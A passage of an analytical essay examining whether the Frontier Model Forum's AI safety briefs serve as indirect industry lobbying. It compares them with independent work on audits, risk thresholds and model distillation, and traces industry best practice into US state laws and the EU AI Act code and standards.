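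These totals overstate how much the companies spend on safety policy. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported, for example, that OpenAI's lobbyists discussed copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing and infrastructure in the first quarter. Google and Microsoft already had large lobbying operations before frontier AI became a political issue. POGO notes that companies disagree about regulation and that some want more of it.

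Critics suspect a division of labour, in which the Forum supplies neutral-looking papers and the members' lobbyists ask for the laws. The disclosures make it possible to check whether the subjects match. Adversarial distillation is a good example:

- On February 23, 2026, the Forum published a brief on adversarial distillation. Anthropic published its own article about distillation attacks on the same day.
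- Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1,560,000 on lobbying in the first quarter. Its lobbyists raised distillation with both houses of Congress and the White House, including in connection with a bill called the AI OVERWATCH Act.
- In June, Meserole told Congress that distillation compounded every cyber threat he had described.
- Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists distillation again, along with AI "Legislation, Regulations and Standards". By then the company had also lobbied the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

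The shared publication date suggests that the Forum and Anthropic coordinated their announcements. That wouldn't be improper, and Anthropic would probably have lobbied about distillation without the Forum. A copied model threatens a developer's income and can give criminals strong capabilities without the original safeguards. The filings don't show that a lobbyist used the Forum's brief, but any lobbyist could have used it and described it as the work of a safety body that doesn't lobby.

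Anthropic's lobbyists also worked on health care, energy, children's online safety and military procurement, subjects on which the Forum has published no briefs. If there is a division of labour, it covers only a small part of what the companies want from government.

### Lobbying as a subsidy

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff, proposes an account of lobbying that fits technical briefs better than the common view of lobbying as pressure or persuasion. The paper tries to explain why lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if their job is to change minds or buy votes.

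"Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that legislators have more goals than time. A legislator may care about both AI safety and rural hospitals, but the office has only so many hours of staff work to divide between them. Lobbyists can offer information about policy, intelligence about politics (such as how colleagues are likely to vote) and labour (such as drafting). This help reduces the staff time needed to make progress on one goal, so the legislator does more on that goal without having changed any opinions.

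Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a matching grant because it is useful only to someone who also puts in effort. Lobbyists concentrate on their allies because the help would be wasted on an opponent.

Published guidance can save legislative staff the same drafting time as lobbying, however the law classifies the two. Suppose a congressional aide has 40 hours to prepare a bill on AI incidents and would need 30 of them to work out what counts as an incident. The aide could instead adapt the definitions in the Forum's paper in five hours, saving 25. A lobbyist could save the aide the same 25 hours by bringing a draft to the office.

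The help also makes some versions of the bill easier to prepare than others. The Forum offers arguments for voluntary reporting of near misses, while an aide who preferred compulsory reporting would have to find or write the arguments for it. A busy aide might choose the voluntary version because it was ready, without deciding it was better.

A lobbyist can choose to help only allies, but the Forum's briefs are free to everyone, including legislators who want stricter rules and critics who want to attack the advice. The Forum's definition of a near miss would be just as useful in a bill that made reporting compulsory. A brief also contains no information about how legislators are likely to vote, and nobody can tailor it in private to one legislator's concerns. Publishing guidance therefore lacks some of what makes lobbying effective, which is a better defence of the Forum than its legal status.

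The subsidy theory doesn't make industry guidance uniquely suspect, because a university that sends Congress a clear report is subsidising its work too. The risk depends on how much help legislators and agencies get from other people. If developers supply most of the usable material, policy may drift towards the options they have made easy to adopt. This is less likely when independent researchers supply just as much, because a developer's brief is then one contribution among many.

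### Who supplies evidence to US agencies

Public comments are one place where researchers can compare these contributions. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, published in November 2026, a team at the University of Washington collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal dockets, or files of proposed rules and requests for information, at 10 agencies. They removed comments under two pages, mass-campaign letters and some other material, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to find every source the commenters cited.

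Longer comments cite more sources, so the researchers adjusted for length. In their model, a business comment of typical length contained about four citations. The last column below applies their ratios to that figure.

| Commenter | Citations relative to a business | Citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society group | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
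| Trade body or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

The differences among the top four groups weren't statistically significant, but all four cited significantly more than businesses did. The gap was largest for research articles, which universities cited at 8.16 times the rate of businesses.

The researchers found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. If businesses were trying to overwhelm agencies with technical literature, their comments should have contained more of it than other commenters' did.

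Trade bodies, the group most like the Forum, cited legal sources at 3.33 times the rate that businesses did and government sources at 2.29 times, but research articles at about the same rate. The researchers interpret this as another division of labour, in which companies argue informally and their trade bodies address regulators in more official terms. The Forum may not be typical, because its subjects are more scientific than those of most trade bodies.

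Commenters of every type cited their own organisations' work. The paper's discussion describes businesses as the most likely to do this, but its table shows that universities were. Universities had written 40.3% of the research they cited, compared with 15.6% for businesses and 1.6% for trade bodies. This is unsurprising, because universities produce far more research, but it suggests that citing one's own work is a poor sign of an attempt to capture a regulator.

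Counting citations is a rough way to measure information. A developer could describe an unpublished test in detail without citing anything, and an agency might learn more from that than from ten references to published papers. The researchers also excluded reports that commenters attached to their submissions, and they put a technical report published on a company's own website in the same broad category as a news story.

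Above all, the study measures the evidence people supplied, not its influence on the rules. Research on influence is mixed. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* cites work by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues, who found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. It also cites Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they referred to a comment. Agencies often mention comments they reject, partly to protect a rule in court.

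The study is therefore useful evidence against the worry that industry swamps public dockets with research. It is much weaker evidence about the Forum's briefs, which reach officials without going through a docket.

### An experiment with state legislators

A subsidy of information works only if officials use it. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), by Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, reports an experiment on an early step towards that use, which is whether legislators engage with the information they are sent. With The Future Society, a non-profit that studies AI policy, the researchers emailed more than 7,300 US state legislators about AI. Some legislators received expert information, some a story about AI's effects, and others a plainer message about the organisation. The researchers then measured who followed links to policy material or showed interest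 in a webinar.

Stories attracted about as much interest as expert information, and both attracted more than the plain message. This counts against the idea that technical knowledge gives developers a special advantage in getting legislators' attention, at least at first. A campaigner with a persuasive story about someone harmed by an AI system could compete with a consortium offering a good taxonomy.

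A story might bring an issue to a legislator's attention, but the legislator would then need definitions, thresholds and reporting deadlines to draft a bill, and a technical brief would be more useful for that. State legislators often have few staff, so they may rely on outside help more than a federal agency with its own scientists does.

The sender was a non-profit, so the experiment can't show how legislators would have responded to AI companies. Researchers could follow up by sending officials the same brief under the Forum's name and under a university's, and comparing how many read each version and how much of its advice they adopted.

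## Whether industry authorship changes what the guidance says

Sending officials the same brief under two names would show whether its source affects how they read it, but not whether a developer consortium and a university would write the same brief. Medical researchers have studied a similar question for about 25 years by comparing trials that drug companies funded with trials that they didn't. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that medicine suits this kind of research because most trial reports declare their funding and trials in the same field are often similar enough to compare.

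### Company-funded research in medicine

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017). The review combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. Together, the papers compared more than 8,000 trials.

| How often studies had this feature | Sponsored studies relative to others (risk ratio) | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
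|---|---|---|---|
| Results showing that the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favouring the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1 means no difference between sponsored and independently funded studies. A ratio of 1.27 means that if 60 of every 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The confidence interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. For harms, it runs from well below 1 to almost 3, so that estimate is too imprecise to show whether the two groups differ.

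The sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment) and about equally well on the other standard checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. A reader who looked only at the methods would therefore have missed the difference. Lundh and colleagues conclude that there is an industry bias that the usual checks can't detect.

One innocent explanation is that companies pay for trials of products they already expect to work. This could account for many of the favourable results, but it doesn't easily explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often.

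*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found a similar pattern among 409 highly cited trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of the trials that industry funded alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both percentages may be high partly because successful trials attract more citations.

A Frontier Model Forum brief resembles a clinical guideline, in which experts read the evidence and tell doctors what to do, more than it resembles a trial. The evidence on guidelines is more limited than the evidence on trials. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 studies of guidelines and three other kinds of advice to examine whether authors with financial ties to a company recommended its drug or device more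 often.

| Type of document | Documents compared | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four combined | 1,456 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

All four estimates are in the same direction, but each interval includes 1, so none alone rules out that conflicts make no difference. The combined interval excludes 1, but the researchers decided to combine the documents only after planning the study. Fifteen of the 21 studies also compared documents that might have differed for other reasons, such as covering different drugs for different patients.

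Nejstgaard and colleagues interpret these findings as an association between financial conflicts and favourable advice. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites the same figure for guidelines but concludes that the influence of conflicts "remains uncertain". Both readings are fair. Authors with financial conflicts probably do give somewhat more favourable advice, but the 26% figure is not settled.

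Experts without financial ties can have interests too. One study in the review found that guidelines with radiologists among their authors recommended routine breast cancer screening about twice as often as others. The study covered only 12 guidelines, and the interval (0.92 to 4.77) again includes 1, which would mean no difference.

These numbers don't transfer directly to AI. A guideline usually either recommends a product or doesn't, so researchers can count the favourable ones. AI safety guidance seldom recommends a product, so researchers would first have to decide what counts as favourable, such as a lighter reporting duty or more control over outside testers.

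### Bias without false statements

The medical research is more useful to readers of AI guidance for showing how bias gets in. A company can mislead without publishing anything false, by choosing which questions to study. *The Science for Profit Model* describes companies funding research that may be methodologically sound but whose focus guarantees a "safe" result. For example, *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a study of projects sponsored by the food industry, in which 40% looked at lack of physical activity as a cause of poor health and 10% at highly processed food. Even if all the exercise studies were right, someone who read them all would still get a misleading idea of why people become obese.

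A sponsor can also choose what its drug is compared with. According to the same article, a 2006 overview found that most industry-funded trials tested a drug against a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. A new painkiller that beats a placebo may be worse than the painkiller it would replace. The choice of baseline for marginal risk raises the same problem in AI.

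Emphasis is harder to assess, but the mismatch between results and conclusions in sponsored trials suggests that it matters. Authors can shift emphasis without intending to. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*, which applies the medical findings to a newer industry, notes that even small gifts can leave researchers feeling indebted and lead them to return the favour unconsciously. It also cites evidence that most industry-sponsored studies of sugary drinks found no effect on excess weight or type 2 diabetes, while nearly all the independent studies found one.

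A few pairs of AI documents can illustrate these mechanisms but can't show how common bias is. That would take many pairs with similar dates and purposes, and readers who grade the advice without knowing who wrote it.

### Outside assessment of frontier models

Developers have a stake in how outsiders test their models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its members use outside assessors. These assessors can check a developer's own tests, test a model with different methods or supply expertise the developer lacks. Five months later, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed a system of independent audits of whole companies as well as individual models. The paper's nearly 50 authors include Dean Ball.

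| Subject | Frontier Model Forum | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The minimum information necessary, with protection for training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Deep but secure access to non-public information, in proportion to the risk; this can include model internals, incident reports and staff interviews |
| Independence | Independent judgement and methods; a sufficiently separate internal team can do some of the work | Outside organisations only; lead auditors own no shares in the developer, and people wait before moving between the two |
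| Pay | A need for "sustainable funding models" | Pay that never depends on the result, and urgent work on alternatives to developers paying their own auditors |
| Publication | Protocols for sharing findings that protect proprietary information; no right to publish | A summary or redacted report for the public, and the full report for the company's board and sometimes regulators |

The two papers agree more about access than the table suggests. Both accept that assessors need more access for some tasks than for others and that a careless assessor could leak dangerous or valuable information. They differ on what to do in doubtful cases. To find out what a model could do if its safeguards failed, an assessor needs a version without them. The Forum writes that a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful", while Brundage and colleagues treat such access as necessary for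 estimating the worst case. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions if a company refuses access without a good reason. The Forum doesn't discuss what should follow a refusal.

Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more. An assessor that depends on one developer for several such fees has a reason to keep that developer happy, even if no single payment depends on the result. The Forum acknowledges that assessors need reliable funding but doesn't mention this danger. To address it, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund, with the first money coming through the Forum.

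The widest gap is on publication. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers can substantially influence whether and when an assessment based on non-public information is published. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists possible protections, including a legal right to publish critical findings, which it traces to work from 2022. The Forum could therefore have discussed such a right in 2025. Brundage and colleagues don't propose one either, at least in their main recommendations.

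Some assessors have since set their own terms. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, lets developers check its reports for confidential business information before publication, but it doesn't let them remove unfavourable results. It has published its own report on GPT-5.5, so OpenAI, a Forum member, evidently accepts an assessor that publishes independently.

Industry authorship may explain some of these differences, but the papers also have different purposes. The Forum set out to describe its members' practices and explicitly excluded broader auditing. Its members often disagreed about how to use assessors, and a paper they can all accept will probably say little about the subjects on which they disagree. Brundage and colleagues deliberately described an ambitious long-term goal. Like the radiologists, several of them have an interest of their own, because they work for organisations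 that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would gain work and influence if audits became routine.

The Forum also includes points that don't flatter its members and that a paper written to reassure officials would have left out. It warns reviewers about developers who cite supportive data and dismiss the rest, or who treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. It reports that safety training often changes a model only superficially and leaves its harmful abilities accessible.

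If the paper is biased, the bias is in its qualifications and omissions. In the executive summary alone, the Forum three times limits outside assessment to "appropriate" circumstances, and it leaves developers to decide when those circumstances arise. The paper includes a good deal about what assessors can test, but nothing about how to stop a developer from suppressing their findings.

### Thresholds in company safety policies

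The Frontier Model Forum and METR, an independent research organisation, have also written about the thresholds in frontier AI frameworks. METR tests models for dangerous abilities and introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. The Forum published *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* in June 2025, and METR published the latest edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* in December 2025.

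The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between two thresholds. The first, an enabling capability threshold, marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm without extra safeguards, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. Once a model crosses it, the developer adds safeguards and uses the second threshold to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or continue training it.

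The second test depends on the baseline. A developer could permanently fix the acceptable level of risk at, say, its 2023 level. The Forum objects that this could hold a careful developer back while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Alternatively, the developer could count only marginal risk, but the Forum admits that this can lead to "risk creep" as small increases add up.

The Forum then sets out its members' positions fairly frankly. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, while Meta asked whether a model made possible something that existing tools, including other frontier models, did not. The Forum also presents, side by side, clauses that a critic of the industry would have wanted readers to know about. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reserved some freedom to relax or reconsider their safeguards depending on what other developers did, though OpenAI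 and Anthropic promised to stay more protective than the competitor in question.

The Forum suggests that developers could commit to standards at least as strict as "the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information for others to match them. This would stop one company from being less careful than the rest, but if they all became less careful, the baseline would fall too. The Forum rightly leaves it to public debate to decide how much risk is acceptable, but developers still have to pick a level in the meantime.

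METR compares 12 companies' policies, mostly by quoting them. It also records which elements each policy contains, and readers can separate the results for the Forum's six members from those for the other six companies.

| Element | Forum members (of 6) | Other companies (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 6 | 3 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 6 | 3 |
| Conditions for halting development | 5 | 3 |
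| Intention to draw out a model's full abilities in tests | 6 | 1 |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 6 | 3 |

METR's independent comparison makes the Forum's members look good, although a policy can include an element in a weak form. The Forum's summary says in general terms that frameworks use thresholds to decide when to pause or restrict "development and/or deployment", but METR's table shows that Amazon is the only member whose policy has no conditions for halting development. METR also quotes the relevant parts of California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice beside the companies' words, so readers can compare a promise with a legal requirement.

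The two papers on thresholds differ less than the two on outside assessment. One likely reason is that company policies are public, so anyone can check a summary against the original. Developers' arrangements with assessors are mostly confidential, which gives an author much more freedom over what to include. METR, too, has a stake in the success of an idea that it introduced.

### A brief on copying models

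Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. Developers routinely distill their own models to make small versions that run quickly or fit on a phone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) covers people who distill someone else's model without permission, often in breach of the terms of use.

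A developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and adds safeguards around it. The safety argument is that someone who copies the model's skill at biology or computer hacking doesn't have to copy the refusals. That person could end up with a capable model that has few protections.

Unauthorised copying also costs American labs billions of dollars in revenue each year, according to an estimate by US authorities cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. The article cites Bloomberg's report that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect copying by Chinese competitors.

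The Frontier Model Forum doesn't mention lost revenue or competitors in its brief. It calls the copiers "malicious actors" more than 15 times in five pages. That term fits a criminal gang that wants a hacking tool much better than a rival company that wants to sell a cheaper chatbot. Both may break the same terms of use, but they pose very different dangers. The Forum distinguishes authorised from unauthorised copying and says it doesn't want to discourage legitimate research, but it doesn't separate unauthorised copying that threatens the public from unauthorised copying that mainly threatens sales.

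A warning can be true even if it profits whoever gives it. A drug company that campaigns against counterfeit medicines protects its income as well as its patients, but the counterfeits may still be poisonous. It is sensible to ask what a writer with no financial stake would have added.

An independent writer would probably have asked for evidence. The Forum reports no case in which someone used a distilled model to cause serious harm, and it has no test results showing how much safety training a student model loses. A rival company can also add its own safeguards to a distilled model. An independent writer might then have applied the test of marginal risk that the Forum recommended in 2024. A distilled copy adds little danger if anyone can already download an open model with similar abilities and strip out its safeguards, but it could add a lot if the copied model is well ahead of anything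 freely available. The added risk will vary from model to model, and the Forum doesn't discuss it.

According to the Institute for Law & AI, in April 2026 the White House issued a memorandum warning of "industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The Institute questions the widespread assumption that distillation is theft.

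It is unclear whether officials used the Forum's brief for either measure. The timing would fit, but officials were also hearing about distillation from Anthropic's lobbyists. In May, Anthropic released its own policy paper, which presented distillation attacks as a key challenge in US-China competition. The Forum, a consortium Anthropic belongs to, wrote only about safety and security and did not discuss that competition.

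### The choice of subjects

The Frontier Model Forum's choice of subjects may matter more than its wording. In its report on thresholds, the Forum names three areas of extreme risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions or rapidly improves itself. At least two of these appear in every member's framework.

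The Forum sets four criteria for treating a risk as special: the model must add to the danger that existing tools pose, the harm must be severe and widespread, there must be a credible path to it, and it must happen quickly or be hard to reverse. As an example of this scale of harm, the Forum cites the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. Many developers have other policies for less extreme risks.

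These criteria exclude many risks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine addiction to AI, systems that facilitate self-harm, and ordinary errors such as false medical information. METR found that Nvidia's policy covers manipulation and large-scale unlawful discrimination, and that Cohere's covers discrimination and child sexual exploitation. Neither company belongs to the Forum, but Google DeepMind does, and by December 2025 its framework also covered harmful manipulation. The Forum can't be blamed for leaving this out in June, when it was working from an earlier version of Google's framework, but no title on its 2026 publications list mentions manipulation.

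The requirement of speed accounts for many of the exclusions. A chatbot that slightly worsened the mental health of 100 million people would do harm on an enormous scale, but slowly, so it might not qualify. Harms of this kind come from customers using the product normally and can lead to lawsuits against the developer, whereas much of the blame for a biological weapon or a cyberattack falls on a criminal.

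Even within its three areas, the Frontier Model Forum's output is uneven. Five of the 18 briefs on its list are about biology, and it has published a technical report on cyber risks. No title mentions autonomous behaviour, the only area where the model itself is the threat. The closest is the January 2026 brief on monitoring a model's written reasoning. The gap resembles the food industry's preference for studying exercise, but a more innocent explanation is that biologists and security experts have decades of experience to draw on, whereas the Forum describes autonomous behaviour as entirely new and without established methods of assessment.

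It is difficult to infer intent from a list of titles. In medicine, *Scientific Meetings in Medical Oncology* cites a review of 36 studies on how sponsors influence research agendas. Seven of those studies used internal industry records and found tactics for steering whole fields towards topics that suited companies' legal and policy positions. Without similar records from the Forum, its choice of subjects is as consistent with a small office concentrating on what its members know best as with an attempt to steer the field.

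That defence is a good one for weapons and cyberattacks. Developers have unreleased models to test and can privately consult specialists about details that nobody should publish. A consortium with a few employees would probably write badly about employment or copyright, and many outside researchers already study those subjects. The narrow scope also burdens the members, because it covers the risks that could lead them to delay a release under their own frameworks.

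Expertise is a much weaker reason for leaving out addiction and self-harm, because developers have records of how people use their products that outside researchers mostly lack. The Forum has no brief on how to test whether a chatbot leaves vulnerable users worse off, although its members are among the few organisations with the data to write one.

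## How industry guidance enters law and official standards

What a Frontier Model Forum brief says and omits matters most when someone with legal power relies on it. A legislature can refer to industry practice in a statute. Regulators can draft a code with the companies it will cover, and an agency can revise its guidance after reading industry comments. A court can use industry custom to judge whether a company was careless.

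Similar wording in industry guidance and official texts doesn't prove influence, because companies and officials often read the same research. The evidence for adoption is much stronger when industry asked for a specific change and officials then made it. Even that wouldn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which also requires a loss to the public and intent by the industry.

### State laws that refer to industry practice

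California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to large frontier developers. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Each must publish a frontier AI framework. According to the bill's digest, reproduced by the news organisation CalMatters, the framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

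The statute doesn't define "industry-consensus best practices" or name the Forum. It also doesn't specify how many companies must agree, or whether anyone outside the industry must. A developer could cite one of the Forum's briefs, its new scale for rating jailbreaks, or a practice that several rivals happen to share.

SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to best practices, but not to adopt them. The developer must then comply with its own framework, however, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A recommendation from the Forum therefore becomes binding on a company only if the company writes it into its framework. One developer might promise to run every biological test with at least 50 variations of each prompt, while another might promise to "review relevant industry guidance and apply it where appropriate". Only the first promise could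 clearly be broken, because the second requires almost nothing.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises this approach. The advocacy group wants federal agencies to be able to set formal standards and hold companies to them, though it accepts that these standards could draw on best practices that emerge from industry commitments. So its disagreement with SB 53 is mainly about who decides which of industry's ideas become compulsory.

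New York and Illinois have copied much of California's law, with some differences.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Duty concerning industry best practices | Describe how the developer "approaches" incorporating them | Describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" incorporating them | Describe the developer's approach to incorporating them |
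| Further control | State review of whether the law needs updating | A new state office that can make rules | A yearly independent audit |

The New York wording, in the text published by the New York State Senate, is slightly stricter. A company that described only a general attitude to best practices would find it harder to claim that it had explained "in detail" how it handles them. Developers must also review their frameworks at least once a year and publish a justification for any material change within 30 days, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The bigger difference is the new office in the Department of Financial Services. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the office has rulemaking authority, which it might use to specify what a credible account of best practices looks like.

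An earlier version of the RAISE Act went further, requiring reasonable safeguards and barring companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the legislature's version was scaled back under pressure from the technology industry, and that the result closely follows parts of California's law. This is fairly direct evidence that companies influenced the statute through ordinary political pressure, but it doesn't show that anyone used a Forum brief.

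In Illinois, industry practice could matter most to auditors. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that an independent auditor must check each year whether a large developer has complied with the Act and must assess its internal controls. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have had such standards for decades, but audits of frontier AI developers are new, so somebody will have to write most of the detailed practices. The Forum has already published a report on third-party assessments, and three of its founders want their planned Standards Authority to accredit auditors. The first audits are not due until 2028, so independent groups have some time to offer alternatives.

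The Illinois law also encourages, but doesn't require, developers to make disclosures "consistent with, or superior to, industry best practices", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

All three states have adopted industry best practice in general, but no particular Forum text. They have also turned an industry practice into a legal duty by requiring frontier AI frameworks, which companies used to publish voluntarily. METR introduced the idea of these frameworks. The requirement fits the strategy that a former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues, in which a large company wants the law to require what it already does. A simpler explanation, which also fits, is that legislators found it easier to pass a duty that most of the affected companies already met.

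### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the code is voluntary and creates no legal obligations of its own. It still has practical force, because companies that sign can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't must show this another way.

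Work on the EU AI Code of Practice began in September 2024. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) describes four working groups with expert chairs and nearly 1,000 participants from industry, civil society and universities. The European Commission appointed 13 experts to lead the process, and they produced three drafts before the Commission published the final code on July 10, 2025, about two months late.

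Developers had better access than most participants, partly by design. The Commission announced at the start that it would invite them to separate workshops with the chairs, because they were the main companies the code would apply to. It also said it would give the other participants minutes of these discussions. There was a reasonable case for consulting developers separately, since only they could say whether some of the proposed tests were practical, but reading minutes afterwards is a poor substitute for attending.

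In April 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that large technology companies had used their access to weaken the EU's AI Code of Practice. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies they named. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, the campaigners had obtained a confidential paper in which Meta called the code's second draft "regulatory overreach". Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the US government also opposed the code and that its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission.

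Two more complaints followed in June. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that campaigners were taking a case to the European Ombudsman over alleged conflicts of interest at consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting. At the end of the month, Nemitz and Oueslati accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access in the final stage, when most of the work was done and other participants had less chance to respond.

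The text moved in the developers' favour between the second and third drafts. The second draft would have required every company with a sufficiently powerful model to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft, published in March 2025, moved this risk to a list of additional risks for companies to consider. The timing fits Meta's complaint, but a general objection to overreach doesn't show who secured this change. Some experts also thought that discrimination was a serious problem but belonged in other parts of EU law. A developer's written request to make this risk optional, dated between the two drafts, would be better evidence of developers' influence.

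The final code isn't what a developer would have written alone. It requires outside evaluators to test the most powerful models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The Forum's paper on third-party assessments, published a few weeks later, still lets developers decide when outside testing is appropriate. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, complained in *AI Act* (2025) that the code imposed "a disproportionate burden on AI providers". Lobbyists often complain about a text that they have already softened, so the complaint alone is weak evidence. Meta's refusal to sign the code is stronger evidence, although the Forum's other five members signed.

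The EU code also resembles the Frontier Model Forum's work on risk. The final version names four risks for special attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. The first three closely match the areas in the Forum's June 2025 report on thresholds, which leaves out manipulation. But many companies' frameworks and independent research already covered those three. The Forum's list of its public comments includes none on the code. There is good evidence that the Forum's members influenced the drafting, but the only evidence that the Forum's own guidance did is its resemblance to the code.

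### The European standards committee

Companies are also heavily involved in writing the technical standards for other parts of the AI Act. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. A company that follows one of these harmonised standards is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirements of the Act. The standards therefore have more legal weight than an issue brief, even though following them is optional.

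Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) examined the joint committee responsible for the standards. Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (2025) reports that 54 of the committee's 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the membership. Almost a quarter of these represented US companies.

Companies alone made up 38% of the committee, slightly more than the one-third limit that American standards bodies traditionally use for safety standards. The comparison is rough because that limit applies to each interest group, and companies don't all have the same interests. For example, a bank that buys an AI system may want much stricter testing than the company that sells it. The figures imply that fewer than 20 of the 143 members worked for US companies, so "Big Tech" was a minority even among the industry members.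 Membership numbers can understate large companies' influence, because they can pay someone to attend every meeting and small charities usually can't. But the committee's experts only draft the standards, and national standards bodies formally vote on them.

Corporate Europe Observatory also complained to the Commission about secrecy, saying that there were no public minutes or lists of participants and that strict confidentiality rules bound the people involved. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) says that transparency is a key principle of standard-setting and points to the standards bodies' mandatory code of conduct, which participants hear about at the start of each meeting. Outsiders can't tell from this who proposed a particular clause. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*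 records that the group later complained to the Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry.

The academic Karen Yeung and a colleague, Shaw, propose taking the most contested standards away from these bodies and having the Commission preside over "common specifications" instead, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The Commission would then be publicly accountable for the result, though it would still need technical advice.

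There is no sign so far that a Forum brief has shaped these standards. They mostly concern high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and the Forum rarely writes about these uses. The committee is better evidence of how industry can influence a formal standard than of what has happened to frontier safety guidance.

### A Forum comment and a NIST draft

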